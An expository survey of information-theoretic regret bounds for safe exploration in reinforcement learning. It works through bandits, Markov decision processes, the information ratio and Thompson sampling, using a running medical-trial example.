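# Information-theoretic bounds on safe exploration in reinforcement learning

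## Learning which actions are unsafe: the problem and the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program, called the learner, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and uses the result to choose better next time. It usually starts without information about what its actions do, so it has to try some of them, and some may do harm. Research on safe exploration studies how to limit that harm. Its basic question is how much harm a learner must do or risk before it can identify which actions to avoid.

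*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the field to William Thompson's work in 1933 and gives medical trials as the original application. The aim was to collect useful data while harming patients as little as possible. A doctor who always gives the treatment that looks best so far may never discover a better one, but continuing to experiment means giving some patients a worse treatment than they could have had.

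Information theory, which grew out of the study of communication in the 1940s, measures how much the learner does not know and how much each trial reveals. We can then ask how much reward the learner gives up per unit of knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) points out that the goal in communication is to send as much information as possible, whereas a learner needs information only for the reward it helps to earn. The learner can therefore sacrifice too much for information, including by causing harm.

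### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner has K actions and T rounds. In each round it picks one action and sees only that action's reward. Each action has its own fixed reward distribution, which the learner does not know at the start. In the basic version, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and a choice in one round does not affect what the learner can do or earn in the next.

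Suppose a learner chooses one of ten actions in each of 10,000 rounds. The actions could be treatments for the same illness and the rounds could be patients who arrive one after another, with the reward measuring how well each patient does on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the actions may be unsafe, meaning their expected harm exceeds a stated limit. The learner does not know which actions are unsafe or how many there are.

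In each round of a contextual bandit, the learner first sees a context, such as the patient's age and other illnesses. A treatment may suit one patient and be terrible for another, so the learner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each context. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a contextual bandit with only two actions. The learner can commit, which means following a policy it already has, or abstain and receive a reward of 0.

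A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states, so an action affects both the reward and the next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. For example, a drug may relieve pain today but rule out surgery tomorrow. A policy assigns actions to states, and its value is the expected total reward from following it.

Some MDPs run in episodes of fixed length and then reset to a starting state, as a video game does, so damage doesn't carry over to the next episode. Others never reset, and an early mistake can keep reducing reward until the end. Liaw and Plaut observe that standard methods for MDPs typically assume either resets or an environment in which the learner can get from any state to any other.

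### Regret

Regret is the reward a learner loses, summed over time, compared with always acting optimally. In a bandit, write μ(a) for the mean reward of action a, μ* for the highest of these means and a_t for the action in round t. Regret after T rounds is then

R(T) = μ*T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

If the best of the ten treatments has a mean of 0.8, giving 100 patients a treatment with a mean of 0.3 adds 50 to the regret. In an MDP, regret is the difference between the value of the optimal policy and the value of the learner's policy, so it includes an action's effect on later rewards.

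Chance affects both the rewards and the learner's choices, so theorists mostly work with expected regret, which still depends on the environment. Worst-case regret is the expected regret in the least favourable environment of a given class. Bayesian regret is the average expected regret over environments, weighted by a prior, which is the learner's initial probability distribution over the possible environments. As results come in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution given everything seen so far.

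*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of starting knowledge. Hard knowledge specifies which environments are possible, while soft knowledge concerns which of them are more likely and changes with the data. Worst-case regret uses only hard knowledge, whereas Bayesian regret uses both.

An average cannot exceed a maximum, so Bayesian regret is never larger than worst-case regret over the same class of environments. It can be much smaller, which matters for safety because Bayesian regret can be low even if the learner does badly in some unlikely environments. For example, if a learner has an expected regret of 50 in environments to which the prior gives 99% probability and 5,000 in the remaining 1%, its Bayesian regret is 99.5, while its worst-case regret is 5,000.

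Most theoretical work aims for regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round, R(T)/T, shrinks towards zero. If expected regret is 3√T, it is 300 after 10,000 rounds (0.03 per round) and 3,000 after a million rounds (0.003 per round). A learner that never improves loses the same amount every round.

A bound on expected regret also limits how often the learner chooses badly. Each use of an action whose mean is 0.5 below the best adds 0.5 to regret, so an expected regret of 300 allows at most 600 such uses on average. Over a million rounds the limit is 6,000, which is a much smaller share of the total, and in this sense the learner eventually acts well.

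Six hundred patients is still a lot, and the losses may all come early, since total regret does not depend on when they occur. Slivkins mentions the stricter aim of bounding the loss in each round, which would avoid such a concentration of losses.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a random quantity X:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; one bit is about 0.693 nats. If an action is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the probability that it is unsafe is 10%, the entropy is 0.325 nats, and at 1% it is 0.056. A quantity that the learner knows for certain has an entropy of zero.

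With ten actions, each equally likely to be the best, the identity of the best action has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A full list of which actions are safe can have a higher entropy. If each action is unsafe with probability one half, independently of the others, there are 1,024 equally likely lists and the entropy is 6.93 nats. A learner does not always need the full list. Lu and colleagues call what the learner sets out to discover the learning target, and they note that if a large share of states gives very low rewards, the learner should avoid those states rather than study them.

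Entropy depends only on probabilities, not on the stakes. Lu and colleagues quote Ronald Howard's 1966 remark that if losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same information. The severity of harm has to enter the calculation through reward or a constraint.

Mutual information is the expected fall in the entropy of one quantity from observing another:

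I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, after one has seen Y. Let X be whether an action is unsafe, with even odds, and let Y be whether one trial does harm. Suppose an unsafe action does harm in 80% of trials and a safe one in 20%. After a harmful trial the posterior probability that the action is unsafe is 80%, and after a harmless one it is 20%. In both cases 0.500 nats of entropy remain, so the trial is worth 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats.

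Entropy falls only in expectation, so the learner can find out something important from a trial and still become less certain. For example, if the prior probability that the action is unsafe is 10%, a harmful trial raises that probability to 31% and the entropy from 0.325 to 0.617 nats.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how easily one can tell data from one distribution apart from data from another:

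KL(P,Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)].

The logarithm of an outcome's probability under P divided by its probability under Q measures how strongly that outcome favours P over Q, with negative values favouring Q. KL divergence is the average of this logarithm when P is the true distribution. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time against a fair coin, it is 0.020 nats per toss, so a single toss gives very little evidence about which coin it is. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time against one that lands heads 20% of the time, it is 0.832 nats per toss.

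The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. Suppose a safe action never causes an accident and an unsafe one causes an accident in 10% of trials. If the action is safe, each uneventful trial adds ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, of evidence for safety. If it is unsafe, the divergence is infinite, because a single accident, the event the learner is trying to avoid, proves that the action is unsafe.

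Mutual information is an average of KL divergences. In the 80–20 example, a learner that considers the action equally likely to be safe or unsafe expects harm in half of all trials. Once it knows which, it expects harm in 20% of trials if the action is safe and 80% if it is unsafe. Each of these distributions has a KL divergence of 0.193 nats from the even one, so their average is also 0.193 nats, the mutual information calculated above. Results that tie regret to information use this link through the information ratio, which is the squared expected regret in a round divided by the information gained in that round.

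### Three ways of representing danger

One way to model harm is as a very low reward. Safe then means safe on average, with harm rare or mild enough for good rounds to make up for it. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, trying each of the ten actions once adds at most 9 to the regret, since one of them is the best, and 9 is small against 10,000 rounds. Liaw and Plaut argue that nearly all the theory of sequential decisions depends on some such assumption that every error is recoverable, and that this assumption allows algorithms to try everything.

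Without a lower limit on losses the calculation fails, because one trial can lose more than the other 9,999 rounds could gain. A catastrophe is a loss so large that later good performance cannot make up for it. Liaw and Plaut model it by capping the reward for committing at 1 and setting no lower limit, on the grounds that a single action can be disastrous but seldom brings an enormous benefit.

A constrained MDP keeps harm separate from reward by giving each action a cost as well as a reward. The learner seeks the highest reward among the policies that keep cost within a limit, so extra reward cannot justify exceeding the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common versions of the constraint, which differ a great deal in strength. The most popular version limits the expected total cost. A chance constraint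 limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the strictest versions require the learner to stay within the limit at every step with probability one.

An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much it matters whether a limit on damage applies to every episode or only to the average. Each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right stops both. Under a strict limit of 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always 5. Under an average limit of 5 units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its average damage is exactly 5, but a sixth of episodes have no damage and about 13% have more than 10 units.

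The natural requirement for a learner that is still exploring is a high probability that every round in the whole run is safe. If an action has a 99.99% chance of staying within the limit each time, the chance of at least one violation over 10,000 independent rounds is 63%. Limiting the risk in each round to one in a million is enough to keep that chance below 1%.

A constraint may also apply only to the finished policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) requires a low probability of entering unsafe states during both training and deployment, and notes that common algorithms for constrained MDPs do not necessarily keep this probability low during training. Its method assumes the unsafe states are known, so the learner only has to discover which actions lead to them.

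The remaining representation is the trap, a state or set of states from which the learner can never recover the lost value. Under this definition, an action is safe if the learner can recover from it, even if it is a mistake. Wachi and colleagues note that conventional algorithms rule out traps by assuming that the learner can eventually reach any state from any other, an assumption that fails in many practical applications. They cite a 2012 method by Moldovan and Abbeel that drops this assumption and requires the learner to remain able to return to its initial safe state.

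Limits on reward do not protect against traps. Suppose using one of the ten treatments leads the regulator to close the trial, so that every later round gives a reward of 0. If the best treatment has a mean reward of 0.8, choosing the trap in the first round adds about 8,000 to the regret, even though every reward is between 0 and 1.

However the danger is represented, the learner still has to find out which actions are unsafe. Liaw and Plaut illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell problem", which they take from earlier work by Plaut and colleagues. One of two actions has an unboundedly good reward and the other an unboundedly bad one, and the learner cannot tell in advance which is which. Exploring more carefully does not help, because the first trial already carries the whole risk. Any useful guarantee therefore needs a further assumption, such as advance knowledge of the constraint,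 a fallback action known to be safe, rewards that change only gradually between similar situations, or a mentor the learner can ask.

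## How the information ratio turns uncertainty into a regret bound

When every reward lies between 0 and 1, the learner can tolerate the loss from trying an unknown action, so the main concern is its total loss before it finds a good one. Russo and Van Roy bound this total for a rule called Thompson sampling by comparing the loss in each round with the information gained. Their theorem covers bandits with a finite number of actions and assumes a correct prior and rewards with a range of at most 1.

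### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling chooses each action with probability equal to the current posterior probability that the action is optimal. If the results from 200 patients give treatment 3 a 40% probability of being the best of the ten, patient 201 has a 40% chance of receiving it. Researchers largely ignored Thompson's 1933 rule until experiments around 2010 showed that it could outperform the leading methods. Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn have since used it.

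Instead of calculating these probabilities, the learner can draw one environment at random from the posterior and take the action that would be best in it. Treatment 3 is best in 40% of such draws, so the learner chooses it with 40% probability. As results accumulate, the same action is best in more of the draws, and exploration gradually stops without a separate rule.

Thompson sampling accounts for how likely an action is to be the best, but not for how bad it could be otherwise. If a treatment has a 10% chance of being the best and a 90% chance of being terrible, Thompson sampling gives it to the next patient with probability 10%.

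### The information ratio

Write A* for the best action, which is a random quantity because the learner does not know which environment it is in. Given everything seen before round t, let Δ_t be the expected regret in that round, and let g_t be the mutual information between A* and what happens in the round (the action and its outcome). The information ratio is

Γ_t = Δ_t² / g_t.

Rearranging gives Δ_t = √(Γ_t g_t). If the ratio Γ_t is low, the expected regret in a round can be large only if the expected information gain about the best action is also large.

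The numerator is squared because small differences are disproportionately hard to detect. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives 0.020 nats of evidence per toss against a fair coin, while one that lands heads 51% of the time gives only 0.0002. The difference in means is ten times smaller, but the evidence is a hundred times smaller. Dividing the difference by the evidence gives 5 for the first coin and 50 for the second, whereas dividing the squared difference by the evidence gives 0.5 for both. With the square, the ratio can stay bounded even when two actions are almost equally good.

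Suppose one treatment helps 80% of patients and another helps 20%, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Thompson sampling picks the worse treatment half the time, which lowers the chance of helping the patient by 0.6, so the expected regret in the first round is 0.3. The outcome provides 0.193 nats of information, as in the earlier 80–20 example, so the information ratio is 0.3²/0.193, or 0.47. If the first patient receives treatment 1 and gets better, the probability that treatment 1 is the better one rises to 80%. In the second round, the expected regret is 0.192, the outcome provides 0.126 nats and the ratio is 0.29.

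### From the ratio to a bound on regret

Russo and Van Roy prove that if the ratio never exceeds some number Γ̄, then

Bayesian regret over T rounds ≤ √(Γ̄ × H(A*) × T),

where H(A*) is the entropy of the best action under the prior. The proof starts by adding up the expected regret of all the rounds. Since Δ_t = √(Γ_t g_t) and Γ_t is at most Γ̄, Bayesian regret is at most √Γ̄ times the expected value of

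√g_1 + √g_2 + … + √g_T.

By the chain rule for mutual information, the information from a series of observations is the sum of what each one adds to those before it. The expected total of g_1 to g_T is therefore the mutual information between A* and the whole history. This equals H(A*) minus the entropy that remains at the end. Since entropy is never negative, the learner's expected total gain is at most H(A*). If ten actions are equally likely to be the best, that limit is 2.30 nats, however long the learner continues.

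The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that √g_1 + … + √g_T is at most √(T × (g_1 + … + g_T)). The expected sum of the √g_t is therefore at most √(T × H(A*)), and multiplying by √Γ̄ gives the theorem.

Cauchy–Schwarz is exact when every round yields the same amount of information, so the bound describes a learner that gains information slowly and evenly. Suppose the information ratio is at most 5, which is the right ceiling for ten unrelated actions. Spread over 10,000 rounds, 2.30 nats come to 0.00023 nats per round, which allows an expected loss of 0.034 per round and 339 in total. If the learner gained all 2.30 nats evenly in the first 100 rounds, it could lose up to 0.34 per round in those rounds and nothing afterwards, or 34 in total. Faster learning thus permits a much lower total loss, but it may expose each of the first hundred patients to a larger loss.

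The argument so far does not depend on Thompson sampling, and *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (Dong and Van Roy, 2018) states the same kind of regret bound for any policy. Thompson sampling matters because we can prove an upper bound on its information ratio. The same upper bounds hold for information-directed sampling, which chooses actions to minimize the ratio.

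### Why the ratio is at most half the number of actions

In a given round, let p(a) be the posterior probability that action a is best. Let δ(a,b) be the change in a's expected reward if the learner found out that b is best. Let D(a,b) be the KL divergence between the distribution of a's outcome given that b is best and the learner's current prediction for a.

For Thompson sampling, the expected regret in the round is

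Δ = Σ_a p(a) δ(a,a).

An optimal learner would choose a with probability p(a), and only when a is the best action. Thompson sampling also chooses a with probability p(a), but given the history, its choice is independent of which action is best, so it earns only the ordinary expected reward of a. When each chooses a, the difference between their expected rewards is δ(a,a).

The information gained in the round is

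g = Σ_a Σ_b p(a) p(b) D(a,b).

The learner chooses action a with probability p(a). The information from a's outcome is the average of the KL divergences over the actions b that could be best.

Pinsker's inequality links the two formulas. For rewards with a range of 1, it implies that δ(a,b) is at most √(D(a,b)/2), so a large change in the mean reward requires a change in the distribution that is easy to detect. In the first round with two treatments, learning that treatment 1 is better raises its expected reward by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8. The upper bound on this change is √(0.193/2), or 0.311.

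With K actions, the bound then takes one line:

Δ² ≤ K Σ_a p(a)² δ(a,a)² ≤ K Σ_a Σ_b p(a) p(b) δ(a,b)² ≤ (K/2) Σ_a Σ_b p(a) p(b) D(a,b) = (K/2) g.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz again. The second adds the terms in which a and b differ, which are all nonnegative, and the third is Pinsker's inequality. Dividing by g shows that the information ratio is at most K/2.

For the ten treatments, the information ratio is at most 5. If each treatment is equally likely to be the best, Bayesian regret over 10,000 patients is at most √(5 × 2.30 × 10,000), or about 339. Thompson sampling therefore gives an average of at most 678 patients a treatment that is at least 0.5 worse than the best.

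The true figure may be much lower. Russo and Van Roy cite a result by Bubeck and Liu that for some prior, no algorithm can achieve an expected regret below √(KT)/20, which is only about 16 in this example. For the two treatments, the theorem gives a bound of 83 over 10,000 rounds. But each outcome changes the odds by a factor of four, whichever treatment the patient received, and one can show that the expected loss in round t is at most 0.3 × 0.8^(t−1). These losses add up to less than 1.5, however long the trial runs. The theorem's bound is so much larger because it also has to cover treatments so similar that telling them apart takes thousands of patients.

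### How shared structure makes information cheaper

We can arrange the terms p(a) p(b) D(a,b) in a table with K rows and K columns. The regret depends only on the diagonal, where a and b are the same action, while the information is the sum of the whole table. If there are many treatments and they are unrelated, the learner finds out little about treatment 2 by discovering that treatment 7 is best, and most entries off the diagonal are close to zero. If the treatments have something in common, those entries are larger, and the learner gains more information for the same regret.

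With full information, the learner sees what every action would have earned. An investor, for instance, can follow the price of every share, including the ones they did not buy. The information ratio is then at most 1/2, however many actions there are. With 100 actions that are equally likely to be the best and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 152, compared with 1,517 for unrelated actions.

A linear bandit lies between these extremes. Each action has d known features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The features of a treatment might be its dose, its duration and whether the patient takes it by mouth. Each result helps the learner estimate the weights, and therefore the value of every treatment, including those that no patient has yet received. Russo and Van Roy show that the ratio is at most d/2. They put the changes δ(a,b), suitably weighted, into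 a matrix whose rank is at most d. The square of the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries is at most its rank times the sum of all its squared entries, so d replaces K in the earlier proof.

More detailed observations also lower the bound. Suppose each treatment combines two of five drugs, which makes ten possible treatments, and the reward is the average of the two drugs' effects. If the learner sees only this average, it faces a linear bandit with d = 5, and the bound is 240. If it sees each drug's effect separately, it has semi-bandit feedback. With d components, of which the learner uses at most m at a time, the information ratio is then at most d/(2m²) if the components' effects are independent given the history. For the five drugs, the ratio is at most 0.625 and the bound falls to 120.

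| Feedback | What the learner sees | Ceiling on the ratio | Regret bound for ten equally likely actions and 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated actions | The reward of the chosen action | K/2 | 339 |
| Linear bandit | The reward of the chosen action, whose mean depends on d features | d/2 | 186 (d = 3) |
| Semi-bandit | The result of each chosen component | d/(2m²) | 120 (d = 5, m = 2) |
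| Full information | What every action would have earned | 1/2 | 107 |

Shared structure can improve safety by letting a learner reject an action without trying it. If a drug does badly in one combination, the learner lowers its estimate for the three other combinations that contain the same drug. But this works only if the assumed structure is real. If two drugs are harmless separately and dangerous together, a model that averages their effects will fail to predict the danger.

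### What prior knowledge is worth

Most earlier regret bounds depended on which environments were possible but not on how likely each one was. Russo and Van Roy's bound accounts for these prior probabilities through the entropy of the best action. Suppose earlier studies give one treatment a 91% probability of being the best and each of the other nine 1%. The entropy is then 0.50 nats instead of 2.30, and the bound for unrelated treatments falls from 339 to about 158. The bound approaches zero as the learner nears certainty about the best action.

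The same calculation works in the middle of a trial, with the posterior in place of the prior. If the results so far have led to those probabilities, the expected regret over the next 10,000 patients is at most 158, regardless of how much regret the learner has already accumulated. Russo and Van Roy suggest using the bound this way to estimate the value of historical data before an algorithm starts.

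The figure of 158 is an average over environments. Each of the nine less likely treatments has a 1% probability of being the best, so an average of 158 allows a regret of up to 15,800 when a particular one of them is. That exceeds the maximum possible regret over 10,000 rounds, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case. If the prior is wrong, the average no longer holds either.

Only uncertainty about the best action enters the bound. To do well, Thompson sampling doesn't need to learn the full list of unsafe actions, which had an entropy of 6.93 nats in the earlier example. Once it is fairly sure that treatment 3 is the best, it rarely tries the others, and it may never discover which of them are dangerous and which are merely mediocre. This becomes a problem only if treatment 3 runs out, because the learner then has to choose a replacement and may know very little about the alternatives.

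### Very many actions

The entropy of the best action can be as high as ln K, which grows without limit as the number of actions K increases. In a linear bandit, this makes the bound looser than necessary. If the dose can take a million values, identifying the best one requires a lot of information, even though a neighbouring dose is almost as good.

Dong and Van Roy solve this problem with rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that asks how much information an approximation requires. They divide the possible environments into groups. Within a group, taking the action that is best in one environment never costs more than ε per round in another. Let θ be the true environment and ψ the group it belongs to. For Thompson sampling they prove that

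Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ̄ × I(θ;ψ) × T) + εT.

The first term is the regret from learning which group the environment is in, and the second is the regret from not distinguishing between environments within that group. Coarser groups make the first term smaller and the second larger.

The proof uses a "compressed" version of Thompson sampling designed to learn only the group. Dong and Van Roy show how to construct this version in each round so that it gains no more information about the group than ordinary Thompson sampling does, and so that ordinary Thompson sampling's regret exceeds the compressed version's regret, measured against a benchmark from the correct group, by at most ε. The earlier argument then applies to the compressed version, with the information about the group replacing H(A*) and Γ̄ now bounding the compressed version's information ratio.

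The actual algorithm is unchanged, and we don't have to run the compressed version. Since the bound holds for every ε, we don't have to choose ε in advance and can use the one that makes the bound smallest.

For a linear bandit whose feature and weight vectors each have length at most 1, Dong and Van Roy need at most (1/ε + 1)^d groups, and the ratio is still at most d/2. With three features and 10,000 rounds, ε = 0.05 gives a bound of 870, ε = 0.005 gives 539 and ε = 0.0005 gives 590. The best ε is therefore close to 0.005, and the bound of 539 holds for any number of actions. For ten actions, the original bound of 186 is much better. The new bound is smaller only above about 250 million actions, but a problem can easily have that many if each action is a combination of many settings.

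Their general regret bound for linear bandits, d√(T ln(3 + 3√(2T)/d)), is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, ignoring constants, because every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least a constant times d√T.

Safety data often consist of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an accident happened. Dong and Van Roy also study a model of such outcomes, the logistic bandit, in which a weighted sum of features determines the probability of a good outcome. Earlier bounds for it grew without limit as the outcomes became more predictable, even though predictable outcomes should be easier to learn from. Their bound avoids this problem, but it relies on the conjecture that the ratio is again at most d/2. They tested the conjecture on randomly generated problems with 2 to 20 dimensions and found no exception, but did not prove it.

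### Choosing what to learn

Dong and Van Roy use the coarser goal only in their proof, but a designer can also build such a goal into the algorithm. The simplest example in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) has a huge number of actions, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One trial reveals an action's reward exactly. Some untried action is almost certainly better than the best one found so far, so Thompson sampling picks a new action nearly every time and hardly ever uses what it has learned.

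The remedy is to settle for the first action whose reward is within ε of 1, which takes 1/ε trials on average, regardless of how many actions there are. Russo and Van Roy compare this rule with Thompson sampling using discounted regret, in which a loss counts less the later it occurs. If the discount is 0.01% per round, so that roughly the next 10,000 rounds matter, the expected discounted regret of Thompson sampling approaches 5,000 as the number of actions grows, while that of the settling rule is at most 100. Settling also helps with safety, because every new action is a risk, and a learner that settles after a hundred trials takes far fewer risks than one that never settles.

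Lu and colleagues generalise this to any learning target. The target could be the best action, the first one that is good enough or a rough model of the environment. Suppose the learner would follow a certain policy, the target policy, if it knew the target. If the information ratio, with losses now measured against the target policy, never exceeds Γ̄, then

Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ̄ × I(target; environment) × T) + regret of the target policy.

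A good target requires little information and yields a policy that performs almost as well as the optimal one. If the target is the best action, the second term is zero and the bound reduces to the original theorem.

With a million unrelated treatments and noisy outcomes, the original bound on regret over 10,000 patients is about 263,000, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 10,000. Suppose instead that the mean rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner looks for the first treatment within 0.1 of the best. The bound that Lu and colleagues give is then about 3,600, including 1,000 for accepting a treatment that may be up to 0.1 worse than the best for each patient.

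A modest target doesn't always help. Lu and colleagues describe a bandit where one action earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn nothing. No other action is nearly as good as the best, so the learner may have to try them all. Learning a target can also incur high regret even when the target contains few nats of information. As Russo and Van Roy point out, every bit is equally hard to send in a communication system, but the regret incurred to gain a bit in a learning problem depends on which actions reveal it. The information ratio can even be infinite for a badly chosen target.

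### What the bound does not limit

The theorem bounds the expected total regret, and the regret in a particular run can be much larger. Since regret as defined here is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that regret with an expected value of 339 reaches 3,390 in at most 10% of runs. A hospital that runs the trial once might reasonably want a stronger guarantee.

The theorem also does not limit how many unsafe actions the learner takes, except to the extent that the reward reflects their harm. We could derive the figure of 678 uses only because the mean reward of each unsafe treatment was at least 0.5 below the best. If an unsafe treatment has a mean reward only 0.01 below the best, a regret of 339 would allow 33,900 uses, more than there are rounds. If the reward leaves out the harm, for example because it measures pain relief while the harm is a rare allergic reaction, the unsafe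 treatment may well have the highest mean reward. Thompson sampling would then settle on it and use it indefinitely, adding no regret.

The theorem assumes a limit on the worst single loss rather than proving one. Pinsker's inequality gives the upper bounds above only because rewards are assumed to have a range of 1.

The theorem also requires that an action affect only the current reward and what the learner knows afterwards. It therefore does not cover MDPs, in which an action may also lower later rewards by changing the state.

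## Extending the bounds to environments with states

Many treatments involve more than one dose. Suppose each of 10,000 patients visits a doctor four times. At each visit the patient has one of five conditions and the doctor chooses one of ten treatments, which affects the patient's current health and their condition at the next visit. Each patient's visits then form one episode of an MDP with S = 5 states, K = 10 actions and τ = 4 steps, and there are L = 10,000 episodes. If the reward at each visit lies between 0 and 1, total regret cannot exceed 40,000.

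*Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Lu and Van Roy, 2019) treats each policy as a single action and the resulting trajectory (the states, actions and rewards of one episode) as its outcome. This makes an episodic MDP formally a bandit, but the earlier theorem then gives a useless bound. A policy assigns one of ten treatments to each of the 20 combinations of condition and visit, so there are 10²⁰ policies. Identifying the best policy can take 46 nats of information, compared with 2.30 for the best of ten treatments, and the ceiling on the information ratio, half the number of actions, rises from 5 to 5 × 10¹⁹. The ceiling is so high because it doesn't account for similarities between policies, even those that differ only at the last visit.

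The learner also has less control over what it finds out than in a bandit, where it can try any action at any time. In an MDP it can discover how a treatment works in severe illness only if a patient becomes severely ill, and reaching that state may itself be the harm. An early error can cut learning short. If a patient dies after the first visit, the doctor never sees what the later treatments would have done.

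### Counting information about the whole environment

Russo and Van Roy's theorem counts information about the best action. Lu and Van Roy consider information about the best policy too hard to quantify, so they count information about the environment as a whole. They look for an inequality of the form

expected regret in an episode ≤ Γ × √(information gained about the environment) + a small error.

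Here Γ² takes the place of the information ratio. Summing as before shows that Bayesian regret is at most Γ√(L × total information) plus the errors.

In a bandit, they derive this inequality from confidence intervals. Each action has an interval around its estimated mean reward, with a width proportional to the square root of the information that one trial of the action would provide. Suppose all the true means very probably lie inside their intervals. Thompson sampling draws an environment from the posterior, so the means in that environment lie inside the intervals with the same probability. Given the history, the best achievable reward also has the same distribution in the sampled environment as in the true one. The expected regret is therefore the expected difference between the chosen action's mean reward in the sampled environment and its true mean reward. Both means very probably lie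 in the same interval, so a large regret requires a wide interval, which makes the trial informative. The argument also covers upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which choose the action whose interval has the highest upper end.

For an MDP, Lu and Van Roy write both sides of the inequality as sums over steps. The error in a policy's estimated value is a sum of errors in predicting the reward and the next state at each step. By the chain rule, the information from a trajectory is the sum of the information each step adds to that from earlier steps. The learner therefore needs intervals only for the 50 combinations of condition and treatment, not for 10²⁰ policies.

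A trajectory may pass through the same state and action several times, and later visits provide less information. Lu and Van Roy therefore base each interval on the least informative visit that could occur in the episode. The interval is valid only once the prior and the data together amount to at least τ − 1 observations of that state and action.

Lu and Van Roy's result assumes binary rewards and independent priors for each state-action pair, Beta for the rewards and Dirichlet for the next states. Apart from logarithmic factors, Bayesian regret is then at most of order τ√(τ × L × total information). The total information is at most of order S²K, because each of the SK state-action pairs has S possible next states. Lu and Van Roy conjecture that it is at most of order SK under suitable conditions, and their simulations support this.

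Structure lowers the total, as it did in bandits. If 20 yes-or-no symptoms describe a patient, there are about a million states. But if the next value of each symptom depends on only three yes-or-no variables, 160 probabilities describe all the changes. The learner can then predict what will happen in states it has never visited. Lu and Van Roy's bound for such "factored" MDPs depends on the size of this shorter description, but it assumes the learner knows in advance which variables affect each symptom.

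### Information-directed sampling in episodes

*Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* (Hao and Lattimore, 2022) proves a bound that does not require a particular family of priors. In its setting, the rewards are known, but the transition probabilities are unknown and may differ from step to step. Every episode starts in the same state. Information-directed sampling chooses a policy at the start of each episode, and at first its learning target is the entire environment.

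They show that the information ratio is at most 2SKτ³, or 6,400 in the example. As in bandits, proving this bound for Thompson sampling is enough. The proof compares the true environment with a mean environment, whose transition probabilities are posterior averages. Given the history, the optimal policy and the policy Thompson sampling chooses have the same distribution, so they have the same expected value in the mean environment. Any regret must therefore come from differences between the true environment and the mean one.

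Those differences are errors in predicting the next state. As in the bandit proof, Cauchy–Schwarz introduces the number of alternatives, here SK, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the prediction errors in terms of KL divergences. The sum of the divergences along the trajectory equals the information gained, provided the steps are independent under the prior. Each prediction error can change later reward by up to τ, which contributes a factor of τ² after squaring. Summing the errors over τ steps contributes another factor of τ.

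The total information about the environment is at most 2S²Kτ ln(SLτ), or about 24,400 nats in the example. Multiplying the two limits gives a regret bound of order √(S³K²τ⁴L), apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 patients the bound is about 1.25 million, far above the maximum possible regret of 40,000. The maximum grows faster than the bound as patients are added, but exceeds it only after about 16 million patients. The theorem therefore shows that the average loss per patient eventually shrinks, but it doesn't usefully limit the losses of the first few million patients.

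Many of those 24,400 nats are irrelevant to the choice of policy. Hao and Lattimore use the rate-distortion method from the previous section to reduce the learner's task to finding the right group of environments. This lowers the information ceiling to about 2,700 nats and the rate to √(S²K²τ⁴L). The bound becomes useful after about 1.5 million patients, but it still exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of √(SKτ), about 14. Thompson sampling has the same guarantee without the impractical search needed to find the right groups.

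For a linear MDP, in which d known features determine the transition probabilities, the bound is of order dτ²√L, regardless of the number of states. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) applies the grouping method to learning from human feedback. The paper replaces the true environment with the posterior average of the environments in the same group.

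Finding the policy with the lowest ratio is also difficult, since it may require searching all 10²⁰ policies. Hao and Lattimore therefore propose a version that maximises expected reward plus a multiple of the expected information. This is equivalent to adding a bonus to the reward for each state and action based on how uncertain the next state is, so standard planning methods can solve it. The regret bound grows by only about 22%. But the bonus depends only on uncertainty, so a dangerous state receives the same bonus as a harmless one that is equally uncertain.

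Hao and Lattimore call their bounds "prior-free" because they hold for every prior that treats the steps as independent. The learner still has to know the prior and update it correctly, and the regret is an average over that prior, so the bounds need not hold in the least favourable environment.

### Prior entropy and the prediction dimension

These bounds grow with the number of states and actions even if a few simple rules govern the environment. Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Entropic regret I: deterministic MDPs* derives a bound that depends instead on the entropy of the learner's prior over a list of hypotheses about the environment. In a deterministic MDP, an action in a given state always leads to the same next state and reward. A prior that favours a few simple hypotheses has low entropy, so it gives a smaller bound.

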